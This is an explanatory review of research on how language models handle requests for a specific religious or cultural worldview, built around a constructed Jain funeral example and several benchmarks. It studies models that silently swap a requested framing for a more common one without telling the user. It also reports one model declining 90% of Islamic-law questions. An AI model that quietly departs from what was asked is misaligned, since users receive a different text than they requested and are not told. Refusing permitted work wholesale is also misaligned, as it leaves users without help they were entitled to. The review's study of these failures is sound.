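# Silent substitution: when language models replace a requested minority worldview with a more common one

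## What counts as silent substitution

Silent substitution occurs when a user explicitly asks a large language model for a text from one worldview and the model writes from a more common one without saying so. The user might ask for a sermon for Catholics, a ruling from one school of Islamic law, or an editorial that a libertarian could sign. The model replaces the framing, meaning the assumptions, authorities, vocabulary and goals that shape how the text treats its subject.

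### A constructed example

In this invented example, a user writes that her grandmother Asha, a Jain, has died, and asks for a short funeral reflection grounded in Jain teaching on karma and rebirth. The model responds with five graceful sentences.

Some background on Jainism shows what the substitution left out. Jainism is an old Indian religion with about seven million followers, according to *Jain Worldview Traditions* (Shah, 2025), an essay for religious education. Jains hold that deeds, or karma, decide the condition of a soul's next life, and that the soul becomes free once it has shed all its karma. *Jaina Afterlife Beliefs and Funerary Practices* (Flügel, 2017) describes the approaching end of the body, in Jain doctrine, as "not a calamity, but an opportunity". *Jain Funeral Practices & Observances* (Salgia, 2004), a handbook for Jains in North America, includes a full memorial service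 that shows what mourners might hear.

| Line in the constructed answer | Idea behind it | Jain counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| "We have come together to remember Asha and to look after one another." | Mourners support each other | Much the same; the service in Salgia opens this way |
| "She is still here, in everyone who remembers her." | Survival in memory | The soul survives and takes another body, whether or not anyone remembers |
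| "Each kindness she did is still travelling from one person to the next." | Good deeds matter for their effect on others | Good deeds also shape the doer's own next life |
| "Be gentle with your grief, and give healing its time." | The mourner's recovery is the goal | Mourners consider how they are using their own short lives, and practise detachment |
| "May she rest." | Death is a stopping place | The soul travels on, and mourners wish it liberation from rebirth |

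The five lines replace karma, rebirth and liberation with memory, influence and recovery. The opening line needs no correction, and nothing in the five is offensive. A grandchild with a hazy knowledge of Jain doctrine might well read them all aloud.

### The three conditions

An answer counts as silent substitution when all of these hold:

1. The user explicitly asked for a particular framing.
2. The text treats its subject from a more common framing instead.
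3. The answer gives no notice of the change.

The explicit request matters because it establishes what the text should have contained. Research on erasure, the harm of pushing people or ideas out of view, has struggled to establish this. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing), Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that showing erasure requires comparing the output with a better alternative, and they find that earlier papers rarely specify one. Their worked example is a machine-written news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". Calling this erasure depends on an alternative sentence, that police officers shot and killed him, and on a judgement that news media play down police violence, both of which people can dispute. An explicit request leaves much less to dispute because the user has named the alternative. It also lets a reader judge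 a single answer, whereas much of the work that Liu and colleagues reviewed looks for a pattern across many outputs.

"More common" means more common in what the model writes. A simple check is to delete the words about Jainism, send the request again and compare the two answers. If they are interchangeable, the model has written from its default framing, the one it uses when the prompt specifies none. The check can miss other substitutions, such as a Hindu text written in response to the Jain request, which differs from the default but still replaces a rarer framing with a more common one.

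An answer gives notice if it tells the user about the change. For example, "I have kept this non-religious so that all the guests can share it" gives notice. A closing suggestion to consult a priest does not, because it doesn't tell the user what the model left out. This condition concerns only what the answer says, so a lack of notice implies nothing about motive. The definition also applies whether or not the model could have done better.

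### Four outcomes and a rate

The request for Asha's funeral could end in four ways:

- Faithful answer: the reflection tells the mourners that Asha's soul has gone on to a life that her own deeds have shaped.
- Refusal: the model declines to write a religious text, and the user looks elsewhere.
- Open departure: the model supplies a general reflection and states that it has left the Jain teaching out.
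- Silent substitution: the model supplies the five lines above and nothing more.

Strictly, a refusal is also an open departure, since the user knows about it. It is counted separately because it leaves the user with no text.

The substitution rate is the share of explicit requests that end in silent substitution:

substitution rate = silent substitutions ÷ explicit requests for a framing

Suppose that 100 requests produce 60 faithful answers, 5 refusals, 10 open departures and 25 silent substitutions. The silent substitution rate is 25%. Of the 40 responses that failed to deliver the requested framing, 25 (about 63%) were silent substitutions. A model could improve on one measure without improving on the other.

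The rate should also be reported with the other three counts, because a model that refuses nearly everything will score very well. Something similar happened in *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025), which put questions of Islamic law to several models and urged them to answer "I don't know" when unsure. On the Arabic questions, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was wrong only about 1% of the time, but it declined to answer 90% of them.

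### Omission, flattening and error

Omission is leaving out a relevant perspective that the user did not ask for. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tests for omission with everyday ethical questions that do not mention religion. In one, a person who had made many mistakes over the past year asked what to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replied with a structured plan of apologies and changed habits, and did not mention confession or repentance. The models tested seldom raised religion unasked, and whether they should is debatable. But the person had not asked for a religious answer, so GPT-5.4 did not override a request.

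Flattening reduces a culture or religion to a few stock features while keeping its name. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) defines flattening as any narrow representation of a culture, and stereotyping as the kind of flattening that relies on a set of stereotypical descriptors. A flattened reflection for Asha might praise only non-violence and vegetarian food, which would be thin but still recognisably Jain.

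The boundary is less clear in practice. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked people from across India to mark what was wrong with stories that GPT-4 had written about their home regions. One participant objected that a story about a wedding in Kolkata called the decorative art "rangoli", a pan-Indian label, instead of the specific term "alpana". The researchers classified this as oversimplification, but it also replaces, in a small way, a regional framing with a national one. If a user asked for a Bengali perspective and the whole story were written that way, it would meet the definition of silent substitution.

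Existing classifications only partly cover silent substitution. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) divides erasure into omission and simplification, regardless of what the user requested. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark for automated detection of cultural errors, has a category called "cultural missingness" for answers that lack essential cultural context and are hollow or generic. The five lines for Asha would fit this category well, but it does not record which framing replaced the missing context or whether the model told the user.

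A plain factual error is a false statement made within the requested framing. For example, a Jain reflection might call Mahavira the first of the Tirthankaras, the great Jain teachers, when he was the twenty-fourth. The sentence "Mahavira will forgive her sins and bring her to salvation" is harder to classify. Shah explains that Jain prayer builds inner strength and does not seek salvation from an external being. The sentence is a factual error if it is a single slip, but if the whole reflection depends on a saviour, the model has substituted a Christian worldview and kept the Jain names.

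### Hard cases

That last possibility points to the most troublesome kind of answer, which keeps the religious vocabulary but changes what it means. Another constructed line reads, "Her karma is the love she left behind, and she is reborn whenever we tell her stories." This counts as silent substitution because it uses Jain words to express the ideas of the memory-and-healing text.

However, not every mention of healing is evidence of substitution. In a handbook by a Jain for Jains, Salgia writes that grief therapists agree on the value of ritual and that funerals begin the healing process. The handbook's service is adapted from one from the United Church of Canada and includes a part headed "Service of the Word". The handbook also reprints passages from the Jain teacher Kunda Kunda that treat attachment to one's family as a delusion and mourning as harmful to the soul, so Jain practice in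 Ohio evidently accommodates both views.

A better test is to look at the reason a text gives for its comfort. In the handbook's service, mourners can take heart because the soul is indestructible and has gone on to another existence, so the consolation depends on the doctrine. The constructed line would be just as comforting without "karma" and "reborn", because its consolation is that she left love behind and we remember her. Some answers will still fall in between, with one paragraph of doctrine and four of therapy. Atif and colleagues let their judges give partly correct answers a middle grade. If a study counts substitutions only as yes or no, its rate will depend on how it classifies such answers.

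When a request is vague, a model can choose among several acceptable answers without substituting anything. If the user had asked for "something spiritual for an Indian funeral", a Hindu, Jain, Sikh or non-denominational text would each have satisfied her. Questions about Islamic law can also have several acceptable answers, because the four major Sunni schools of law recognise one another as valid but sometimes disagree. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) includes 800 multiple-choice questions that ask for "the ruling" on a topic and offer each school's ruling as an option. None of the options is wrong, so a model's answers show only which school it favours when the question names none.

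Other questions in the same benchmark name a school. One asks for the Shafi'i position on congregational prayer, which is that it is a duty of the community as a whole, while the Hanbali school holds that it is a duty of each individual. Abdelaal and colleagues report that models sometimes answer such questions with another school's ruling. This is close to silent substitution, but it is unclear whether two of the conditions are met. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not disclose a substitution. It is also unclear whether the ruling they chose came from a more common school. Preferences differed between models, and after a correction for the number of models tested, only one of the 26, Claude Opus 4.5, departed significantly from an even spread.

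A similar rule applies to disagreement within a tradition. Shvetambara and Digambara Jains differ over scripture and practice, so if a request is for a "Jain" reflection, a text that either community would accept as its own is faithful. If the request is for a Digambara reflection, only a text that Digambaras would accept as their own is faithful. Someone still has to judge what a community would accept, and its members will not always agree. Bhagat and colleagues chose not to calculate agreement between the people who helped build their classification because what one participant found inaccurate might seem fine to another. Any measured substitution rate therefore depends partly on who judges the texts.

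### Why "minority" is relative to the model

Here, a minority worldview is one that is rare in a model's training text or output, whatever its share of the world's population. Jainism is small by both measures, unlike religion in general. According to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), 75.8% of people identified with a religion in 2020. Muslims made up 25.6% of the world's population and Hindus 14.9%. A Muslim framing can still be a minority framing in the output of a model that seldom produces it.

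The pattern also depends on the task and the model. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the religions that four models assigned to the people they described. The usual answers were "Christian" and "unaffiliated", with Hindus, Jews and Muslims at low percentages or zero in most cases. GPT-4o-mini described 53.6% of men as Christian, compared with 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are older models, but the results show that the default is not always secular and has to be measured for each model. Christianity can also be the usual religion for invented characters but rare in advice about a marriage.

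In the Kolkata wedding story, the majority framing came from a national mainstream, but sometimes it comes from a larger branch of the same religion. In the English part of the test by Atif and colleagues, GPT-4o gave fully correct answers to 56% of questions about the Hanafi school and 37% of those about the Maliki school. The researchers suspect that the web has more material on the Hanafi school than on any other. To count this as substitution, we would need to know that the wrong Maliki answers were Hanafi rulings, and we can't tell that from the scores.

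### How models are trained and judged

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, which makes it good at continuing similar kinds of writing. In post-training, developers use instructions, ratings and written rules to shape how it answers. Wingate and colleagues call the pretraining text "enormous and uneven", and argue that post-training commits a model to a specific set of values. Either stage could plausibly have led to the five lines for Asha. The pretraining text may include little about Jain funerals, or raters may have preferred gentle prose that suits everybody.

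Researchers who want to score thousands of answers often use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers against a written rubric. In the study by Wingate and colleagues, the judge gave credit for any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. That rubric suits a study of omission, but it would be a poor test for silent substitution, because a text can mention karma and still argue from a different worldview.

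The reliability of automated marking also depends on which model is the judge. Atif and colleagues measured agreement between automated and human marks using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o's agreement with the human markers was 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic, close to the humans' agreement with each other (0.82 and 0.69). Claude 3.5 Haiku's agreement with the human markers was 0.73 in English but only 0.46 in Arabic.

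## Tests of religious answers, with and without an explicit request

Researchers who test language models on religion usually ask questions that don't mention religion. A few tests supply someone's faith, the words "in Christianity", or the name of a theological position. Only a test that names a framing can detect silent substitution. Tests that don't name one are still useful because they show the default framing, which a model might substitute for a requested sermon or ruling.

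### Questions that leave religion out

The AllFaith benchmark, which Wingate and colleagues released in May 2026, measures only whether models leave religion out of their answers. Most of its questions come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers and their partner institutions wrote the rest. The researchers instructed a language model to discard any WildChat question that mentioned God, prayer, scripture or a named religion, and to keep the others only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or some comparable belief. The benchmark includes "How to practice forgiveness?" and "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?"

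The researchers asked 27 models each of 150 questions once. Under the rubric described earlier, the LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored an answer 1 if it mentioned religion at all and 0 if it did not. The average was 0.084, or about 13 answers in 150. Most models scored near 0.1, but xAI's Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more than the others.

Whether 13 is too few depends on what people expect, so the researchers also surveyed 1,125 American adults. Each person rated ten questions, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The average rating was about 3 ("maybe"). The instructions described questions that might come up between two ordinary people, so the ratings show what Americans expect from each other and only indirectly what they want from a chatbot. Across questions, people's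 expectations correlated weakly with the models' behaviour (0.257, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

The survey covered 343 questions, and the benchmark keeps the 150 with the largest mismatch between people and models. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the researchers chose these questions partly because models had left religion out of the answers, so the 0.084 is a poor guide to how often models do so in general. One of the questions is "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 replied that it is about 13.8 billion years old and scored zero. Wingate and colleagues object that the reply ignores creation narratives and the long dialogue between cosmology and religious belief, but plenty of religious people would presumably be content with that answer.

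The scoring is also odd in places. GPT-5.4's advice to the person who had made many mistakes, described earlier, suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor" but scored zero, while the rubric gives full marks for mentioning meditation, which many people practise without any religion. The paper also contradicts itself. Its abstract says that models mention religion less readily on practical troubles such as grief, but its results section lists grief among the themes with higher scores. The safest conclusion is that models rarely mention religion unprompted on questions like these, though how rarely and on which subjects remains uncertain.

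### The same questions under two rubrics

Gloo, an American company that sells technology to churches, has tried to measure the reasoning in an answer as well as its mentions of religion. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that use the same 807 questions about seven areas of life, from health and money to faith. In the general test, LLM judges take the role of secular experts in each area (Gloo, *Flourishing AI Initiative*, 2025). In the Christian test, called FAI-C, they take the role of Christian experts and use a rubric that includes ideas such as stewardship, repentance and vocation. Because the questions are the same, a lower score on FAI-C mostly reflects the change of judge and rubric.

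All 20 models in the December 2025 round scored lower on the Christian test. The average fell by 17 points, from 78 to 61 out of 100. Individual falls ranged from 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model on both tests, to 22 for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. The table compares these results with those in Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), which repeated the exercise in June with 36 models.

| Area of life | General score, December | Christian score, December | Fall, December | Fall, June |
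|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 79 | 48 | 31 | 30 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 | 21 | 16 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 | 19 | 15 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 | 16 | 12 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 | 11 | 9 |
| Character | 66 | 56 | 10 | 9 |
| Health | 80 | 75 | 5 | 6 |

Health scores fall least because Christian and secular advice on looking after the body largely agree. Skytland and colleagues also report that the models' factual knowledge held up well, and that they lost points on interpreting situations and giving guidance.

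They call the underlying pattern "procedural secularism", a default framing they define by three features: the answer avoids theological commitments, puts individual autonomy and well-being first, and relies on therapeutic or consensus-based moral language.

The main example is a user struggling to forgive a close friend who hurt them deeply. The typical answer calls forgiveness a tool for the user's own healing and recommends journaling, a therapist and time. It adds that letting go of resentment often helps the person who forgives more than the person forgiven. The answer that scores well on the Christian test cites Ephesians 4:32, on forgiving others as God has forgiven them, and suggests prayer and perhaps a trusted pastor or counsellor.

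The two answers share much of the same practical advice: both allow for time, separate forgiving from reconciling, and mention relief from resentment. But in the typical answer that relief is the only reason to forgive, while in the Christian answer the user also has a duty to forgive because God has forgiven them. If the user had asked how a Christian should forgive, the typical answer would have been silent substitution, and hard to spot, because a churchgoer could agree with every sentence in it.

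In a second example, a user with a successful career feels persistently empty and wants a deeper purpose. The typical answer discusses core values and "serving a cause larger than yourself", then recommends self-reflection and perhaps a therapist. The quoted phrase could come from a sermon, but here the user is meant to find the cause by introspection. The Christian answer quotes Augustine on the restless heart and treats purpose as something God gives.

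A model can also make the same change by replacing single words. Rude Vulture's *Chinese LLMs Outperform US AI models in Christian values benchmark*, a web article about Gloo's results, reports that models frequently wrote "higher power" for God, "mindfulness" for prayer and "values" for virtue. These replacements would be good evidence of silent substitution if they appeared in answers to people who had asked about prayer. But the report is second-hand, and "frequently" is too vague to serve as a rate.

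None of the questions behind the 17-point fall requests a Christian answer, so the models did not override a request. A judge applying one tradition's rubric, whether Christian, Buddhist or Marxist, would also probably mark down any general-purpose answer. Skytland and colleagues list benchmarks for other worldviews as future work. Until someone runs them, the fall can't show that models serve Christianity worse than other worldviews.

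The marking is also open to doubt because the judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are closely related models, so their agreement is weak evidence that a pastor would agree with either. Gloo also has a commercial interest in the result. Steele Billings, one of the paper's authors, is president of Gloo AI, according to Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?*. Gloo has said that its own models, which it tunes on Christian material, beat others by more than 30 points on faith, which is about the size of the gap its benchmark found.

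Gloo suggests that the gaps narrowed in June mainly because Grok 4 was dropped from the list of models and several OpenAI models with small falls were added. But one of those OpenAI models, GPT-5.2, was also in the December results, and its fall shrank from 17 points then to 4 in June. Its Christian score rose from 66 to 78 while its general score barely moved, so either its answers or the marking changed.

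GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, scored zero on several faith questions in December and in the 70s and 80s in June, when its answers used religious vocabulary more directly. Since the published weights are fixed, the difference may mean that the framing of a single answer varies a good deal from run to run. Wingate and colleagues asked each AllFaith question only once, because informal trials had suggested that mentions of religion did not vary. Asking each question several times would be safer.

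The most important remark in the FAI-C paper for silent substitution is Skytland and colleagues' concession that models can produce confessional text, meaning text written from within a faith, "when directly prompted". They leave open whether an instruction to answer from a Christian perspective would raise the scores, and they propose testing the same models with and without one.

### Mentioning someone's religion

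A user can mention a religion without asking for its framing. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to write short emails from a financial adviser to a client about the importance of investing in global stocks, buying a house or buying life insurance. The prompts described each person as Christian, Muslim or Hindu, or gave no religion, which makes 16 pairings. Three researchers ran every prompt on every model in about May and June 2025 and collected 432 emails.

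Here the models readily departed from their secular default. Explicitly religious language appeared in 72% to 83% of the emails, depending on the model, and only 13% to 18% had no religious framing. When the prompt gave neither person a religion, none of the emails mentioned one. When adviser and client shared a religion, the email appealed to it in 24 of 27 scenarios. In one, ChatGPT had a Muslim adviser explain that planning ahead "is part of fulfilling our duty to family and community".

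A single adjective in the prompt was usually enough to bring religion into advice about the stock market. This is nearly the reverse of procedural secularism, and it counts against any simple theory that models avoid religion. The prompt asked for an email from one character to another, which may have contributed, since models have more freedom when writing in character than when advising a user directly.

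Khan and colleagues found that the models used Islamic terms such as "halal" and "Sharia-compliant" more often and more fluently than Hindu terms such as "Grihastha", the householder's stage of life. They suspect that the training data contain more about Islamic finance. Emails to Hindu and Muslim clients were also more deferential, while emails to Christian clients and those with no stated religion more often used a plain "you should".

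The prompts state who the people are but do not ask for a religious perspective, such as a Hindu view of investment. The researchers therefore count religious language as bias, whereas a test of silent substitution would count some of it as success. They also studied only the wording of the advice, not whether the recommendation changed. This is a serious gap for Muslim clients, because many Muslim scholars regard conventional life insurance as unlawful, and a cooperative alternative called takaful exists for that reason. An email that opens with "Assalamu alaikum", speaks of duty to one's family and then recommends an ordinary policy would score as strongly religious in this study, even though the recommendation ignores the Islamic objection to such policies.

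### Adding "in Christianity"

The AI Christian Benchmark comes closer to testing an explicit request. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA*, the French version of its report, compare ethics scores for 46 models with and without a mention of Christianity. One question asks whether adultery is wrong if the user's spouse fully consents, and its partner adds the words "in Christianity". The average ethics score was 2.3 out of 5 without the mention of Christianity and 3.9 with it.

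Two words thus closed 1.6 of the 2.7 points that separated the models from a perfect score, or about 59% of the gap. That is good evidence that models respond to a named religion. It also leaves 1.1 points unexplained, and silent substitution is only one of the things that could explain them. Some invented answers to the adultery question show the difference:

| Constructed answer | What has happened |
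|---|---|
| "Yes. The couple made their vows before God, so a spouse's consent cannot set them aside." | The answer is faithful to the request |
| "Most churches teach that it is, but Christians differ, and only you can decide what is right for your marriage." | The answer reports the Christian view and then hedges it |
| "Christian marriage rests on honesty, so an agreement you both made openly betrays no one." | Consent decides the matter under a Christian name, which is silent substitution |

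Judges may also mark down an accurate statement of a religious teaching because they follow a different one. For example, the Catholic Church teaches that a valid, consummated marriage between Christians lasts until one of them dies, while many Protestant churches allow remarriage after adultery.

An average can't distinguish these cases. If a hundred answers average 3.9, nearly all of them may have scored about 4, which would suggest widespread mild hedging, or 73 may have scored 5 and 27 scored 1, which would be much more worrying. To calculate a substitution rate, someone would have to sort the low-scoring answers by what went wrong in each.

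On the same benchmark, the models did better than humans on multiple-choice questions about the Bible, so ignorance of the text is an unlikely explanation. Ethics scores varied enormously across the Ten Commandments, and Graham and Noble single out sexual ethics as an area where Silicon Valley's models depart sharply from Christian teaching. This pattern fits a model that falls back on consent and autonomy where secular and traditional Christian morality conflict. It fits doctrinal disagreement nearly as well, because churches disagree more about sex than about theft.

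The wording of the request also matters. "Is adultery wrong in Christianity?" asks for a report on what Christians believe, which a model can give accurately from the outside, as an encyclopedia would. Asha's granddaughter, in the earlier example, wanted a reflection that reasons as a Jain would. A model that passes the first kind of test might still fail the second, which requires it to keep the religious framing through a whole text without a question that repeats it. Christianity is also an easy case because models are trained on a vast amount of Christian writing, so a rise from 2.3 to 3.9 does not guarantee a similar rise for "in Jainism".

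### Naming a creed, a school or a denomination

Models may do better when the request is more specific. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, the 2025 edition of the same project, had seven Christian scholars grade seven AI products on common questions such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Does God exist?" The questions came with no added context. The benchmark did not test requests for answers consistent with the Nicene Creed and a particular tradition because, according to the report, every product can score 100 out of 100 on them.

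If that is right, silent substitution should be rare when a Christian user names a creed. This is a striking concession from critics of these models, but they made it in a methods section and did not grade answers to requests that name a creed. The later score of 3.9 suggests some caution, although the two editions asked different questions and "in Christianity" is a looser request than naming a creed.

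The 2025 edition is more informative about hedging. GPT-4o answered "Who is Jesus?" with headed sections for Christian, Islamic, historical and other views. The Gospel Coalition calls this the "all sides" approach and objects that it makes Christianity look like one option among many. A person who had requested a Christian answer could reasonably complain, but the headings make the change of framing obvious, and the user can read only the Christian section. The forgiveness answer in Gloo's example has no heading that identifies its point of view as therapeutic.

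Neither Christian benchmark is much help in detecting substitution between denominations. In the 2025 edition, scores of 65 or above broadly reflect the Nicene Creed, which Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches share, while those of 80 or above reflect historic Protestant confessions. A faithful Catholic answer could therefore score lower than a Protestant one. Skytland and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out matters on which churches disagree, such as the theology of the sacraments, so their test would not detect a model answering a Catholic's question with Protestant teaching, as long as the answer was recognisably Christian.

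The *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* (2026), from the University of Bremen's media research centre ZeMKI, has the kind of material needed for a proper test. It contains 960 answers to a religious question, written by Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each model answered as 12 theological personas, six Christian and six Muslim. The researchers collected ten answers for each combination of model, persona and channel (the ordinary website or the programming interface).

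Every prompt assigns a theological position, so each one explicitly requests a framing, and ten repetitions would show how much that framing varies from run to run. The dataset does not include a substitution rate. A researcher could look for one by removing the labels and asking members of each community which answers they would accept as their own. If answers for a smaller tradition were repeatedly acceptable only to members of a larger one, that would be direct evidence of substitution.

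Islamic law suits this kind of test especially well because its schools give different rulings on definite questions. The tests of Sunni law described earlier left it unclear whether the wrong rulings came from a more common school. Substitution would be easier to identify on a question where a minority school differs from all the others. Ja'fari law, which most Shia Muslims follow, permits a marriage for a fixed term, while the four Sunni schools forbid it. If a user asks for the Ja'fari ruling and the model replies that Islam forbids such marriages, a marker could see immediately that it has substituted the majority's answer.

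A test along these lines would need free-text answers and, for comparison, the same question with the school's name removed. The marker would record whose ruling the model gave, as well as whether it was right. If the marker recorded only whether it was right, the results would not distinguish a substitution from an ordinary mistake.

### Whether a secular default is neutral

Much of this research grew out of a dispute about how models answer when nobody has asked for a religious answer. Critics argue that a secular answer only appears neutral. Wingate and colleagues write that "secularism is not necessarily neutrality", and Skytland and colleagues say that models carry an unacknowledged worldview, which users absorb through repetition. They call this "digital catechesis", after the instruction that churches give to new members. Their benchmark measures only answers, so the effect on users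 is a conjecture. The claim that models carry a worldview has better support, since the typical answer about forgiveness takes a position on why people should forgive that a Christian or a strict Kantian could reasonably reject.

One objection to religious answers that nobody requested is that they are proselytising. Wingate and colleagues accept this as a reasonable worry for AI companies, and the financial emails show that it is a practical one. When a religious adviser wrote to a client whose religion the prompt did not mention, the email appealed to the adviser's religion in 21 of 27 scenarios. Khan and colleagues point out that this could alienate a client who has another faith or none. More people can at least use secular advice, such as keeping a journal, than advice to pray, which an atheist is unlikely to follow.

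The AllFaith researchers say they do not want religion in every answer. They suggest that a better response might mention religious resources as one possibility, ask whether the user would like that perspective, or include clergy among the people to turn to. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes their aim as calibration, meaning that a model should recognise when religion is relevant without assuming that the user wants it. Paul Martens, director of Baylor University's ethics centre, told reporters that the group hopes for "a real conversation" with AI companies, according to Deseret News' *studies find religious bias in ai models* (2026).

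Part of the disagreement comes from using "neutral" in two senses. An answer can be neutral in what it presumes about the user or in the reasons it gives. The secular default presumes fairly little, but its reasons belong to a particular outlook. An answer that gave no reasons would be useless to someone struggling to forgive a friend. So the critics seem right that the default has content of its own, but it does not follow that a religious answer would be fairer to a user who has said nothing about religion.

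The survey supports the modest version of the AllFaith proposal, since an average of "maybe" is a reasonable basis for offering a religious perspective but hardly for assuming one. The survey covered only the United States, and respondents who were more religious expected more religion, so the right amount probably varies with the audience. Even an offer requires a choice of words. Mentioning a pastor involves a guess about the user's religion, while "spiritual advisor" is the sort of generic term that Gloo's critics dislike.

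The Gospel Coalition proposes instead that when a prompt concerns a particular religion, the model should answer from the consensus of that religion's adherents. The model would end with a line stating which perspective it took and asking whether the user wanted another. The rule would apply to every tradition. Deciding what counts as the consensus would be difficult where a tradition is divided, and the answer could favor a large branch over a small one. But users could see from the closing line which perspective the model took, which would be enough to keep many substitutions from being silent.

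Most of the dispute disappears when the user explicitly asks for a religious answer. Graham and Noble want far more Christian ethics in these products, but they say they do not expect it from any of them unless the user asks. A company worried about proselytising has no reason to object in that case either, because the user brought up religion.

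## Experiments that vary the cultural request

Graham and Noble's paired questions about adultery differed by only two words. Researchers who study national culture often use the same design. They hold a task fixed, vary only how clearly the prompt specifies a culture, and compare the answers. For Asha's funeral, a researcher could send the request once with no mention of Jainism, once with a hint (the family met at a derasar, a Jain temple), and once with an explicit request for Jain teaching. The earlier check for silent substitution compared the first and third versions. If the answer to the second version matches the answer to the first, the model missed or ignored the hint.

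### From a hint to a statement

The language of a question is a weak hint about where the user lives. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The researchers call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap.

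They measured it in seven models with two-option questions, such as which of two names is more likely "here". The explicit version began with a sentence like "I live in Turkey". For Turkish, the gap is:

gap = score in English with "I live in Turkey" − score in Turkish without it

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya 8B, a model designed for many languages. Larger models tended to have smaller gaps. For example, the gap was 22 points for Gemma 2 27B and 35 for Gemma 2 9B.

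This subtraction changes both the language and the statement about the country, so a model that reads Bengali badly would show a gap even if it could use hints well. A second test reduces this concern. When the researchers put one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, the gap shrank considerably. The models evidently had the knowledge and needed only a small cue to use it.

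Stating the country had a cost in open-ended writing. The researchers collected 30 answers to each of 24 story prompts, with and without the statement. With it, each model's stories became more alike, and an LLM judge found them more stereotypical. A user who names a culture may therefore escape the default framing only to get a flattened version of their own. (Steering the models internally avoided much of this.)

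Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested a finer scale of hints. Their dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 conversations between a user and a chatbot, set in ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. Each conversation leads to a question about a picture, such as the temperature on a thermometer, and comes in six versions. For a French user, they look like this:

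| Version | What the user reveals |
|---|---|
| Question only | Nothing |
| Neutral conversation | Nothing specific, only phrases such as "an online platform" |
| One hint | A purchase from Fnac.com, a French retailer |
| Two hints | Also a phone number in the French format |
| Full conversation | The same two hints, with the conversation continuing to its natural end |
| Stated country | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

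In 3,672 of the conversations, the question was about temperature, distance, speed, area or price, and the researchers checked whether the answer used the right unit for the user's country. They prompted the model to suit its answer to the user's cultural background, which it had to work out. In a separate task, they asked the model to name the user's country.

The two tasks should be closely linked. An ideal model would weigh the answer for each possible country by how likely that country is:

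P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | conversation, country) × P(country | conversation)

Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to the user being French and 20% to her being American. If it also matches each country to the correct units, it should give the temperature in Celsius about 80% of the time. Its accuracy on units should therefore be about as high as its accuracy on countries.

One hint raised the models' accuracy in naming the country from near zero to around 80%. Their accuracy on units started higher, between about 30% and 60%, because a model can guess a plausible unit from the picture, but it rose much more slowly. With two hints, the models named the country almost perfectly but still lagged on units. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model except Llama 3.2 11B, which seemed unable to connect the country with its units.

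Reasoning before answering helped, most of all when the prompt told the model to infer the user's background first. With that instruction, the best model in each family did at least as well on units as on countries. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had almost no gap after a single hint, while the smaller Qwen and Gemma models still had large ones. Miao and colleagues conclude that models store the relevant facts separately and often fail to combine them. They tested fairly small or inexpensive models, and the trend with size suggests that the strongest current models would make fewer of these mistakes.

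### What a unit of measurement can show

Units make a clean test because each country has standard ones, and a simple program can search the answer for them. People also mostly agree about what the hints mean. When annotators who had lived in the countries answered in the chatbot's place, they gave the expected unit 91% of the time.

A respectable average score could still hide complete failure on some questions. Eight of the ten countries use metric units throughout, so a model that always answered in metric units and dollars, regardless of the user, would be right in about 74% of the 3,672 conversations. Without hints, the models scored lower than that, so their defaults were less consistent. Complete failure is most likely on questions about prices. With no information about the user, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars, and the other models did much the same.

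The dollar is the familiar example of an American default, but for temperature the American convention is the minority one. When an American user receives an answer in Celsius, the scale used by most of the world has replaced Fahrenheit.

Correct units are also weak evidence that a model can write from a requested worldview. An oven at 40 °C is as hot as one at 104 °F, and nothing else in the answer depends on which the model writes. Asha's funeral reflection can't be converted like this, because a Jain version gives mourners a different reason for comfort. A model could learn which word to use where, pass CAPRI, and still write a reflection about memory and healing with the word "karma" added.

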